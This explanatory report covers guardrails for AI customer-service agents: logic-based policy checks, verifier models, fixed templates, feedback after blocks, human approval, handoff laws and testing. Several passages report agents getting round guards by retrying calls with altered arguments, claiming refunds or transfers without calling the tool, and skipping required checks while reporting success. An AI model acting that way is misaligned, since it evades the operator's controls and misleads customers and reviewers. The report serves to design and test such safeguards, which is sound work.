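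In June 2026, AWS added automatic refinement of these descriptions and a tool that changes a policy until it passes the operator's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, AWS, 2026). The tool saves work, but the tests have to cover every important exception, because the tool may not fix a faulty rule that no test checks.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) proposes another way to find translation errors. The software translates a rule into logic, back into ordinary language, and into logic again, then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, at least one step went wrong. If they agree, the translation is probably faithful, although the same misreading could persist through all three steps.

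### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own figure, and the announcement doesn't explain how AWS measured it.

A research paper by the service's developers gives a similar number for something narrower. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report more than 99% *soundness*. An, Bayless and colleagues, in an undated version with the same title, define this as

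soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked).

A check that approved nothing would score 100%. The developers acknowledge this and also report recall, which here is the share of correct answers that the check approves. They tested 563 questions and answers about policy documents three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and compared their system with other checkers.

| Check | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
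|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, all three translations agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35 (6.3%) | 400 (35.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 (21.1%) | 976 (86.3%) |
| RefChecker | 137 (24.6%) | 860 (76.0%) |
| MiniCheck | 195 (34.9%) | 954 (84.4%) |

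The strictest setting has a soundness of 99.4%, but its accuracy, as the word is normally used, is 42.4%, meaning that 42.4% of all its decisions were right. It approved 179 answers, of which 10, or about one in 18, were wrong. The 99% in the August 2025 announcement may come from other tests, since the announcement came before the paper. If it refers to soundness, "accuracy" is a misleading word for it.

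If an agent wrote 1,000 replies, 100 of them wrong, the rates in the table mean that the strictest setting would let two wrong replies through and hold back 766 correct ones. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several answers from a model, would let 21 wrong replies through and hold back 123 correct ones. The developers argue that holding back an answer isn't a failure, because it can go to a revision step or an employee. That makes sense for a mortgage offer, but an agent would be of little use to an airline if 766 of its 900 correct replies went to staff.

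The test may understate how well the service works, because nobody had corrected the automatically extracted rules. In a separate case study of Ryanair's refund policy, human corrections raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 of 44 to 20 of 44 and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two of 18 to none. With so few cases, the true rate of approving wrong answers could still be as high as 15%. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who made the corrections.

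The work took several person-hours, partly because the policy was unclear. It begins with a general rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The software extracted these as conflicting rules, and the check returned "impossible" for a correct answer about denied boarding.

All of this assumes that the wrong answers in the main test resemble real ones. The developers created the wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions, and they acknowledge that real models may make different mistakes.

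### What the logic leaves out

AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says she can hand in homework late because she has a fake doctor's note. The check may approve this if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

As with Winston and colleagues' solver, the verdict is only as reliable as the facts supplied. If the customer says she booked 18 hours ago and the agent agrees, the service can return "valid" even though the booking record shows 36 hours. The operator has to include the record's data in the text and make sure it overrides what the customer remembers.

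The logic check can reach a valid verdict from the right facts without confirming that anyone has started the refund. If the customer is entitled to one, "your ticket will be refunded" passes whether or not the agent has called the cancellation tool. Tang and colleagues' checker covers this problem.

A true statement can also mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that logically sound statements regularly lead people to conclusions the facts don't support. For example, if a customer is entitled to a refund, "you will receive a refund or a voucher" is logically true because only one of the two has to be true, but most customers would think they can choose. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest using a language model to look for misleading statements after the formal check. This works because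 language models tend to draw the same unsupported conclusions as people.

Automated Reasoning checks also don't stop a message by themselves. They return a verdict and feedback, and the operator's program has to decide whether to send the reply, rewrite it or ask the customer a question. If the operator only records the verdicts, the checks can help monitor mistakes but won't stop them from reaching the customer.

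### A verifier for every reply

A verifier can judge a whole reply without translating it into logic. *Designing layered guardrails for reliable AI agents* (Bae, 2025) describes a "supervisor model" at Decagon that does this. Before each message goes out, the model checks whether it stays on topic, fits the conversation and agrees with the known facts. If it finds a problem, it can revise the reply or escalate the conversation. Bae gives no error rates.

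Whether the check can catch an error in "your ticket will be refunded" depends on the information it receives. With the policy and the booking record, it can detect that the refund is forbidden. It also needs the tool calls and their results to determine whether a permitted refund has started. If it receives only the customer's and agent's messages, it may approve the sentence as a natural answer to a polite request.

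Language models are a poor choice for checks that code can do exactly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) compares several methods for checking whether a text follows instructions, all using GPT-4.1. Each of the existing methods wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of texts. GPT-4.1 also tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words.

Catching leaks of confidential data requires both code and a verifier. Twelve of the models that Sadon and colleagues tested told a customer her company's internal risk score in at least one run. Code can search every outgoing reply for the score itself, such as 0.82, but it would miss "we consider your account high-risk". A verifier could recognise the paraphrase if its instructions identify the rating as internal.

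### Fixed wording

For answers where a mistake would be expensive, the operator can write the text in advance. The model only identifies the request, and ordinary code chooses the message and fills in the details. For a refund, the template might be "We have cancelled reservation [number]. We will refund [amount] to your original payment method." The code sends it only after the cancellation tool reports success, and takes both values from the tool's result. Replicant's announcement for callers from New York works the same way.

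The program must also prevent the agent from making the same promise in its own words. If the agent can add an introduction to the template, it can write "your ticket will be refunded" there. The simplest solution is to send the template alone. Otherwise, the added text needs its own check.

Fixed wording can still be false, for example when nobody has updated a template after a policy change. Operators can also require false statements. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, the operator instructed the agent never to say that a refund was denied, only that the request was with Finance for review, although nobody had sent anything to Finance. If that sentence were a template, it would mislead every customer who received it.

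Fixed wording also handles unusual cases badly. If only one of two passengers on a booking is ill, the customer may get a correct paragraph that doesn't answer her question. Operators can therefore reserve fixed wording for a few statements, such as confirmed refunds, legal notices and payment deadlines, and let the model write the rest.

### Classifiers for incoming and outgoing text

Two tools from 2023 shaped how many developers think about checks on text. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails let developers define which topics an assistant may discuss and check its inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard checked both users' messages and the assistant's replies against its categories of harm. AWS now offers similar content filters and topic policies, which allow or block a text.

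A topic policy and a harm filter would both allow "Your ticket will be refunded" even if it were false, because the sentence is harmless and an airline's agent is supposed to discuss refunds. These classifiers help with other problems, such as abusive replies or requests for investment advice. AWS recommends combining them with Automated Reasoning checks, which ignore text outside their own policy and so can't detect off-topic replies.

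Since 2023, vendors have moved from general filters towards checks that use more of the context. Decagon's supervisor model compares the agent's reply with facts, and AWS's logic checks compare it with a policy. In November 2026, AWS previewed two classifiers that use the system prompt and earlier messages as well as the latest one, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). These classifiers look for attempts to manipulate the agent and for security threats, so they wouldn't help with a mistake about a refund.

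Decagon uses a classifier to detect customers who try to misuse the agent. Like OpenAI's input checks, it runs while the agent works. The program can hold the final message or certain actions until the classifier's result arrives. A check on the reply can't start until some of the reply has been written.

### Showing a reply word by word

Many chat assistants *stream* their replies, showing each word as soon as the model produces it. This lets the customer start reading almost immediately, but a check can't stop words that were shown before the check finished.

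A check on an unfinished sentence can easily be wrong. "Your ticket will be refunded" might continue "within 5 to 7 business days" or "only if the airline cancels your flight". Only the first ending makes a false promise to the customer with the 36-hour-old ticket. If the software judges the first five words alone, it either blocks a correct explanation or releases a false promise.

AWS avoids this problem by not supporting streaming for Automated Reasoning checks, so the operator has to submit the complete reply. According to An and colleagues, a check with three translations takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. If the model needs four seconds to write a reply, the customer waits 9 to 19 seconds before seeing anything.

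The program could instead release one sentence at a time. This shortens the wait, but a sentence may be misleading without the condition that follows it. For example, a customer could read "Your ticket will be refunded" before "This applies only to insured passengers" appears. Checking a paragraph at a time would catch more of these cases but make the wait longer again.

Another option is to hold back only the replies that could do damage. If the customer has asked about a refund, or the agent has opened their booking, the program can show a fixed message such as "I'm checking your booking" until the full check is done. It can stream lower-risk replies, such as directions to the check-in desk, without waiting. The program has to choose before the reply begins, so it may choose wrong, for example when the agent offers a refund in an answer about baggage.

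A chat program can also delete a sentence after showing it, but the customer may already have read it, copied it or closed the window. A voice agent can't delete what it has already said, so its check has to finish before the program turns the text into speech. But a pause of several seconds can make the caller think the line has gone dead.

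## What should happen after a check objects?

A guard that blocks a forbidden cancellation prevents a mistake, but the customer still has a ticket she doesn't want. The next step depends largely on the message the guard returns to the agent. The airline's cancellation guard had three messages, which instructed the agent to explain why the policy forbids the cancellation, to ask the customer to confirm, or to hand over to an employee because booking data was missing.

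### Two responses to the same block

Suppose the guard blocks the cancellation of the 36-hour-old ticket and returns only "Error: call rejected." The agent can't tell whether the policy forbids the cancellation or the booking system is down. It may repeat the call, perhaps with a different reason for cancelling. After several failures, it tells the customer there is a technical problem and she should try again tomorrow. When she tries again the next day, the guard blocks the cancellation again and the agent gives her the same explanation.

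Now suppose the guard returns the facts behind the block: the ticket is economy, it has no insurance, the flight is operating, and the free period ended at 03:00 this morning. The agent can explain this and stop trying. It can also tell her that the airline allows customers with economy tickets (though not basic economy) to switch to other flights on the same route. That may solve her problem if she only wanted to cancel because a meeting had moved.

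### Matching the response to the reason

| What the check found | What should happen next | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped a step it can do itself | Return remediation to the agent | It hasn't looked up the reservation |
| Only the customer has the missing information | Ask her | She hasn't confirmed |
| The reply is wrong, but the booking is right | Rewrite the reply and check it again | It gives the wrong date for a refund |
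| The policy forbids the request | Refuse and explain | The ticket is 36 hours old |
| An employee may allow the action | Hold it for approval | The refund exceeds the agent's limit |
| The agent has no way to settle the request | Hand off | She has already flown part of the trip |

Operators can easily confuse the first two rows. When Kang and colleagues compared the checklist generated for POLICYGUARD with the policy, they found that the checklist required the customer to supply her reservation number herself. The policy lets the agent look up the number if she doesn't know it, so asking her again would only delay her.

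Refusals and handoffs are also easy to mix up. If the customer has already flown part of her trip, the policy requires the agent to transfer her to an employee. If she wants to change the number of passengers on a booking, the agent should refuse, because the policy doesn't let employees do that either and a transfer would make her wait for the same answer.

Rewriting the message works for mistakes in wording, but if the agent has promised a permitted refund without starting it, it is better to start the refund.

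### Does specific feedback help?

In the POLICYGUARD experiments, Kang and colleagues measured how much each guardrail lengthened conversations in which the customer was entitled to a change. ToolGuard returns a fixed error text, while POLICYGUARD's verifier writes feedback specific to the conversation. Without a guardrail, these conversations averaged between 18 and 23 turns, counting both the agent's and the customer's. The last two columns show the extra turns per block on the same tasks, calculated from the published counts.

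| Agent | Extra turns, ToolGuard | Extra turns, POLICYGUARD | Per block, ToolGuard | Per block, POLICYGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that fixed error messages lead agents to retry blindly, while specific feedback usually lets them correct themselves in one turn. The per-block figures support this only for Gemini. With GPT 5.4 and Sonnet, POLICYGUARD's conversations were shorter mainly because it blocked fewer calls. LEANGUARD's hints had a modest effect on how often agents later completed a blocked action properly. Specific feedback is still worth sending because it adds little overhead, but avoiding unnecessary blocks may save customers more time.

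### Limiting the number of attempts

A second attempt is right if something has changed, for instance if the customer has now confirmed. If nothing has changed, a code guard will return the same verdict and the agent has wasted a turn. With a verifier, repeated attempts are riskier because one of them may get through. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves a certain forbidden refund 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

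1 − 0.95^n,

which is about 14% for three attempts and 40% for ten. Real attempts aren't independent, because the verifier sees much the same conversation each time. But the agent may describe the refund differently on each attempt, and one description may persuade the verifier.

Agents can also get past a code guard by changing the call. Kang and colleagues suggest that this may be why agents skipped more of the required lookups with ToolGuard. The program should count all attempts to cancel the same reservation, even if the other arguments change. If it counted only identical calls, an agent could reset the count by giving a new cancellation reason.

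Winston and colleagues gave their agent up to three attempts, and Kang and colleagues capped each run at ten errors. A benchmark run ends at its limit, but a real customer would still be waiting for a response. The program should then transfer her to a human or give her a final refusal, depending on why it blocked the action.

POLICYGUIDE (Kang et al.) avoids blocking the agent endlessly by letting an immediate second attempt through. For refunds, it is safer to keep blocking and limit the number of attempts.

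### Avoiding a second refund

Sometimes the program can't determine whether its first attempt worked. Suppose it sends the payment system a request to refund $208 and receives no response. Either the request never arrived, or the payment system issued the refund and its response got lost. The customer may receive $416 if the program sends the request again, or nothing if it doesn't.

The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the program attaches to the request. The payment system stores the label with the result. If it receives another request with the same label, it returns the stored result without paying again. Stripe, a payments company, supports this, but according to its documentation it may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old. A retry the next day could then issue a second refund, so the program should first look up whether the refund already exists.

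The program should create the key, because the model may write a new tool call after a timeout. If each call got a new key, the payment system would treat the second call as a new refund. The key should belong to the refund the customer agreed to and stay the same however many calls the agent makes. A key made only from the reservation number and the amount would be too broad, because it would block a legitimate second refund if the airline owed the customer the same fee for two bags.

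Until the program confirms whether the refund went through, the agent should tell the customer that the airline is checking it. If the agent says the refund failed, she may ask an employee for another one. If someone tries the refund again, a spending cap that counts refunds with unknown outcomes, like LEANGUARD's, limits the airline's loss.

### When the guardrail itself fails

A guard can crash, lose its connection to the booking system or take too long. The program must then refuse the action, hand it off, or carry it out unchecked, as POLICYGUIDE does. Kang and colleagues mention that an operator can combine POLICYGUARD with human review and fail-closed handling, which refuses the action when the guard fails.

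The choice should depend on whether the operator can undo the action, which isn't always obvious from the kind of action. The fictional airline refunds the difference when a customer downgrades to a cheaper cabin, so it can usually reverse a mistaken upgrade before the first flight. Its policy lets customers add checked bags but not remove them. During a short outage, the program could therefore allow an upgrade that the customer has clearly requested and flag it for review, but hold a request for an extra bag. It should also hold cancellations, because another customer may buy the seat. Flight searches can continue, but if the identity check is down, the agent shouldn't open customers' records.

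Refusing can do irreversible harm too. A customer who asks to cancel after 23 hours and 50 minutes loses her free cancellation if the guard is down for 15 minutes. The program should record when she asked, and whoever handles the request later should apply the cancellation rule as of that time.

Handing requests to employees works for an isolated failure but can overwhelm them during a long outage. If 2,000 customers an hour need a check and employees can handle 200, the queue grows by 1,800 an hour. A form that records each request and its time would at least preserve customers' rights until the guard is working again. The form also has to work when the chat is down. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, quotes a bank customer who complained of a chatbot stuck on its typing screen and no customer service number to call.

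### Human approval is another check

When the program holds a refund for approval, an employee becomes the next check, and she can also miss violations or block permitted actions. She may be especially likely to miss violations because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than those working alone. Some also followed the aid's wrong recommendations, even though reliable instruments on the screen contradicted them.

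Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. These percentages don't apply to employees who approve refunds, because the work is different, but those employees also start from a proposal that is usually correct.

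Reviewers who see too many warnings may start approving actions out of habit. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, because systems often warn about minor risks, but someone who rightly dismisses most warnings can easily dismiss an important one too.

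People also miss errors more often when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for an object in a series of images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Suppose an airline has 10,000 proposed refunds, 100 of which break the policy. An employee who reviews them all will find a violation in only one case in a hundred. Suppose instead that code settles the clear cases and sends her 300 refunds, including 90 of the violations. Now 30% of her cases are violations and she has much more time for each case, but she never sees the other ten violations.

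The approval screen should show the booking record and the relevant rule beside the proposed refund. This may not be enough, since the students in the flight experiment had the correct readings in front of them and still made mistakes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice about meals, for example by having them choose first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people liked them less. The airline could give an employee the booking, ask whether she would allow a refund, and only then show her the agent's proposal.

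She also needs the authority and the time to refuse. If refusing means writing a report while approving takes one click, a busy employee has a reason to approve. In a follow-up experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. An airline that judges its reviewers only by speed gives them the opposite incentive.

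An approval should cover only the action the employee saw. If the agent changes the refund amount afterwards, the program should ask for approval again. Silence shouldn't count as approval either. If nobody answers in time, the refund stays on hold and the customer gets a new date for the decision.

### Handing the customer to an employee

A handoff should start when the customer asks for a person, the policy requires a transfer, the agent has used up its attempts, or a check is inconclusive on something important. Vendors already offer some of these triggers. Salesforce's Agentforce can offer to connect the customer with an employee after a fixed time without a solution, and can hand over the conversation when the customer asks for one, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*.

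Ordinary code should make the transfer, because an agent may announce a transfer without calling the tool that makes it. Both missing and unnecessary transfers caused failures in POLICYGUIDE's telecom tests, so operators need to count both.

The employee needs to know who the customer is, what she wants, which action the program blocked and why, and what the agent has already promised her. If a refund request timed out, the employee also needs the request's idempotency key to avoid accidentally issuing a second refund. Salesforce's employees see the same console the agent used, and Genesys, another vendor, passes on the full history. That saves the customer from repeating herself, but a long transcript is slow to read. A summary helps if its facts, such as the booking time, come from the airline's systems. A summary based on the agent's messages could repeat the mistake that led to the handoff.

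Customers can lose money when they can't get out of a chat. The CFPB collected complaints about what it called "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. One customer, whose credit card payment was due that day, expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles.

The report was not binding, though it was still on the bureau's website in July 2026. California has a newer law on reaching a person, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses must let customers ask for a person through a simple command or menu option during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give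 the customer an appointment within one business day.

Businesses don't break California's chatbot law if an IT outage or another emergency prevents them from complying. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. Customers may still be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims based on violations of other laws, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*.

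New York City proposed a similar rule on 20 October 2026. Businesses would have to offer a transfer in a single step or, if nobody is available, explain how else to get help from a person. Customers wouldn't have to justify their request, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). The rule wouldn't cover airlines or national banks, which fall under federal jurisdiction. The city is accepting comments until 18 December, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), so the wording could still change. In Ireland, customers buying financial services online or by phone have been able to ask for a person since 3 July 2026, under rules that implement an EU directive, according to Polish Express' *Masz prawo do rozmowy z człowiekiem. Jak nowe prawo ogranicza chatboty*.

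Reaching a person doesn't guarantee a solution. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether employees will solve problems if they must follow scripts or lack authority, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. California's law doesn't address this problem. It defines a customer service agent as a person who provides service or support and doesn't mention power to issue refunds. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a fixed time limit would push employees to end calls sooner, PYMNTS reports. An operator that tracks only how quickly customers reach a person would miss both problems.

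### Messages that start a legal process

Some messages need to reach a particular team even if the agent could answer them itself. Mondaq's examples include "That transfer was not mine", "I revoke authorization" and "I need an accommodation". Each may invoke a legal right, which the customer may not realize.

A check on incoming messages can look for these requests. Keywords alone are a poor method, and the CFPB warned in 2023 that chatbots may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses certain words. A language model can recognise more phrasings, but the operator should set it to flag doubtful cases, because an ordinary question flagged by mistake takes an employee a few minutes, while a missed dispute can cost the customer money.

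The check should create a case in the disputes system before the agent replies. In one complaint in the CFPB's report, a bank's chat service promised a customer who was disputing a charge that it would open a dispute and provide a conditional credit within 48 hours. The following week, there was neither a dispute nor a credit. A second chat agent confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute, made the same promise, and couldn't provide a case number. It's unclear from the complaint whether these agents were chatbots or people, but in either case, a reply should say that a dispute is open only if the disputes system has returned a case number.

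The case also has to follow the right legal procedure. Under Regulation E, the rule on electronic payments, a valid notice must identify the customer and her account and indicate why she thinks there is an error. If she has logged in, the program already has the first two, so the agent only needs to ask for the reason. The bank can require written confirmation within ten business days of a spoken notice, but the spoken notice starts the process. So the program should record the time of the customer's first message and forward the case while the agent collects the details.

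When a customer reports a billing error on a credit card, the agent should give the address and deadline for written notice under Regulation Z and say that the chat may not count as that notice. Whether it counts can depend on the channel and on what the bank has told its customers, so Mondaq advises companies to decide how to route these reports before they launch the chatbot.

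## How strict should a check be, and how is it tested?

A check that blocks at the slightest doubt will miss few violations, but it will also block many legitimate requests. How strict the check should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### When to block

Suppose the agent proposes a refund, and the check estimates a probability p that the refund breaks the policy. If the program allows the refund, the expected cost is p × C_v, where C_v is the cost of a missed violation. If the program blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_b, where C_b is the cost of a false block. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple model. Blocking is cheaper when

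p × C_v > (1 − p) × C_b,

which rearranges to

p > C_b / (C_b + C_v).

Suppose a false block costs the airline $8, because an employee has to sort it out, and a forbidden refund costs $400. The program should then block any refund with more than about a 2% chance (8/408) of being forbidden, even one that is 97% likely to be fine. In 100 such cases, blocking them all costs 97 × $8 = $776, while allowing them all costs 3 × $400 = $1,200.

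The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the worst outcome is an unwanted $50 checked bag, the threshold is about 14%. An operator that checks every tool equally strictly will be too lenient with some and too strict with others.

The cost of a false block is also easy to underestimate. The $8 covers the employee's time, but not the cost of a customer giving up, buying a ticket she didn't need, or booking with another airline next time. If a false block costs $40 instead, the threshold for refunds rises to 9%.

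The program can also send a refund to an employee for review. If a review costs $3 and the employee always decides correctly, the program should allow refunds with less than a 0.75% chance of being a mistake, block those with more than a 62.5% chance, and send the rest to the employee. Reviewers sometimes decide wrongly, so the range worth sending to them is narrower.

All of this requires a trustworthy probability, and many checks don't provide one. Code guards and POLICYGUARD's verifier return only a verdict. An operator could have a verifier produce a number, but a score of 2% is useful only if about two in a hundred calls with that score are violations. For a check that returns only a verdict, the operator can use test results to estimate how often a blocked call is a real violation.

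### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose the agent proposes 100,000 actions, 1% of which break the policy. A check that catches 90% of violations and wrongly stops 5% of permitted actions will block 900 of the 1,000 violations and 4,950 of the 99,000 permitted actions. About 85% of its blocks are wrong, because permitted actions are so much more common than violations.

Such a check can still be worth having. A blocked action has a 15% chance of being a violation, well above the 2% threshold. The 900 violations it blocked would have cost $360,000 at $400 each, while the false blocks cost $39,600. But if a missed violation cost only $40, the check would prevent $36,000 in losses and cause $39,600.

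The balance also changes as the agent improves. At $8 and $400, this check breaks even when about 0.11% of actions violate the policy. Below that rate, the operator would be better off removing it or making it less strict.

False blocks accumulate when an action has to pass several checks. If five independent checks each wrongly stop 2% of permitted actions, together they stop

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

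Together, the checks wrongly block about 9,500 of the 99,000 permitted actions, although each check looks accurate by itself. The total is lower if the checks tend to block the same actions, but it can't fall below 2%, the rate for a single check. ToolGuard can accumulate false blocks in this way because it has a separate function for each rule.

To measure the false-block rate, someone has to judge each block against the policy and the state of the conversation, because a raw count includes correct blocks too. With GPT 5.4, POLICYGUARD blocked 95 of 233 calls on tasks where the customer was entitled to a change, according to Kang and colleagues. Some of those blocks were correct at the time because the agent had skipped a step. On one task, Gemini's verifier blocked nine calls, and its reasons included both a correct objection to using two travel certificates and fussy demands for disclosures.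 All four runs still succeeded, compared with three without a guardrail.

### Delay and running cost

A check takes time and money to run, even when its verdict is right. FORGE's rules usually take less than a millisecond to evaluate, but a verifier takes longer because it has to process the conversation and generate a written judgement. The table gives the results from Kang and colleagues' airline tests. The last two columns show the extra cost of running the models, calculated from the totals for 200 conversations.

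| Agent | Median wait for an approved call, POLICYGUARD | Average task, no guard | Average task, POLICYGUARD | Extra cost per conversation, POLICYGUARD | Extra cost per conversation, ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 7.9 s | 32.4 s | 45.3 s | 1.1 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 s | 38.7 s | 57.7 s | 1.6 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.2 s | 67.5 s | 112.3 s | 0.7 cents | 1.5 cents |

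A check that blocks too often can be expensive to use even if running it costs little. ToolGuard calls no language model during the conversation, yet with Sonnet and Gemini it cost more than the verifier did, probably because its frequent blocks made conversations longer and the operator pays for every additional turn by the agent.

For most operators, the added delay will matter more than the added cost. Over 100,000 conversations with GPT 5.4, the verifier would add about $1,100 and about 360 hours to the time customers spend in the chat. The delay could probably be shortened by storing and reusing repeated parts of the prompt, a common technique that Kang and colleagues didn't use.

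Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. POLICYGUARD added 7% to 21% to the model bill, because it runs only before the agent makes a change. POLICYGUIDE runs after every customer message, and on the airline tasks it costs at least six times as much as the unguarded GPT 5.4 agent.

### Tests before the check can block

The simplest tests give the check one case at a time. For the 24-hour rule, the programmer would try bookings just under and just over 24 hours old, one booking for each exception, and one with no booking time. Each case that the check should block should be paired with one that it should allow, with only one fact changed. For example, two customers who are ill could each have an economy ticket booked 36 hours ago, one insured and one uninsured. If the check blocks both, it has missed the insurance exception.

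These tests can be wrong too. ToolGuard generates its tests from the same reading of the policy as its code, so a misreading can affect both. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports many faulty drafts from a system that builds test tasks for agents. The system first ran each draft to confirm that a reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed. In 1,451 rounds, this check rejected 349 drafts. A review of the requirements then rejected 638 that had passed it.

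The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. In 323 rounds the test didn't evaluate the requested outcome, and in 255 it required something the instructions didn't mention. An operator can take a similar first step by running the tests on two dummy guards, one that allows everything and one that blocks everything, both of which should fail. But a person who knows the policy still has to read the tests, because a dummy guard won't reveal that a test requires the literal word "yes".

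Testing rules one at a time also can't show whether they work together, so the tests also need sequences of actions, such as the four $40 refunds that each pass a $50 cap. If the checks miss a sequence that breaks a rule, the operator may have to move a check, add one, or give an existing one access to more information. According to *Compositional Policy Violations*, the right repair depends on which step in the process changes the quantity that the rule limits.

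Operators can test a check on real customers' wording by replaying past conversations. For each recorded tool call, software gives the check what it would have seen at that moment, including the data as it stood then, and records the verdict. If the check reads today's database instead, a reservation that the agent cancelled last month will already be listed as cancelled. When the operator changes an existing check, employees can save time by reading only the cases where the old and new versions disagree.

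Replay shows what the check would have blocked, but not what would have happened next. The agent might have asked for the missing confirmation and completed the change, or tried the same call five times. To find out, the operator needs simulated customers, who can answer the agent's new questions. These simulations may also show that a check makes the agent worse even though it detects mistakes accurately. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* proposes a lightweight test to identify such cases before deployment, and concludes that the test's main benefit is showing when not to intervene.

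Grading for these simulations should cover the agent's steps as well as the result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in conversations with a perfect τ²-bench score. Of the 723 violations it counted, 449 were a message and a tool call sent in the same turn, which the benchmark's policy forbids. In another 11, the agent did a calculation without the calculator tool that the policy required. Most of these would not harm a customer, but the benchmark's grading would also overlook a missing confirmation.

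Next, the operator can run the check silently on live conversations. The program records each verdict but carries out the action regardless, so false blocks don't inconvenience customers. Employees judge all the would-be blocks and a sample of the approvals. This gives the operator the violation rate in its own customers' conversations, which it needs for the base-rate calculation and can't get from a benchmark.

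A silent run can also show that a check catches almost every mistake only because it flags almost everything. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) found this problem outside customer service, in programs that AI systems wrote for video games and computing tasks. The programs' built-in checks missed 52% to 89% of the failures by OpenAI's Codex, depending on the task. A detector outside the program missed far fewer, but it reacted to any kind of change and raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases where the program still worked.

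While a check runs silently, real violations go through. For a mistake the airline can't reverse, it makes more sense to send every doubtful case to an employee during the trial. A fixed cap on refunds hardly needs a silent run, because the operator can count how many past refunds exceeded it.

### Sampling after launch

Once the check can block actions, the operator tends to learn of false blocks from customer complaints. A customer who receives a refund she wasn't entitled to has no reason to report it, so the operator has to look for missed violations among the actions the check approved.

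A small random sample of approved actions finds few of the violations the check missed. In the earlier example, the check approved 94,150 actions, 100 of them violations. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one violation on average and would have a 35% chance of containing none. The operator can instead review every refund above $300 and 1% of the smaller ones, as long as it corrects for the different sampling rates when it estimates the total.

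Reviewers should rely on the tool results and the booking record rather than the agent's account of what it did. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow long rulebooks, rates the agent's own report as the least reliable part of a run's record. Some agents skipped a required check and carried on as if it had succeeded, and others ran the check and then acted against its result.

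### New models and changed policies

Changing the agent's model can make a well-tested check unsuitable, even if the check stays the same. The same ToolGuard code helped GPT 5.4 but hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6. A more careful agent may also push the violation rate below the check's break-even point. And if the new agent phrases its summaries differently, a check that searches for particular words may no longer find them.

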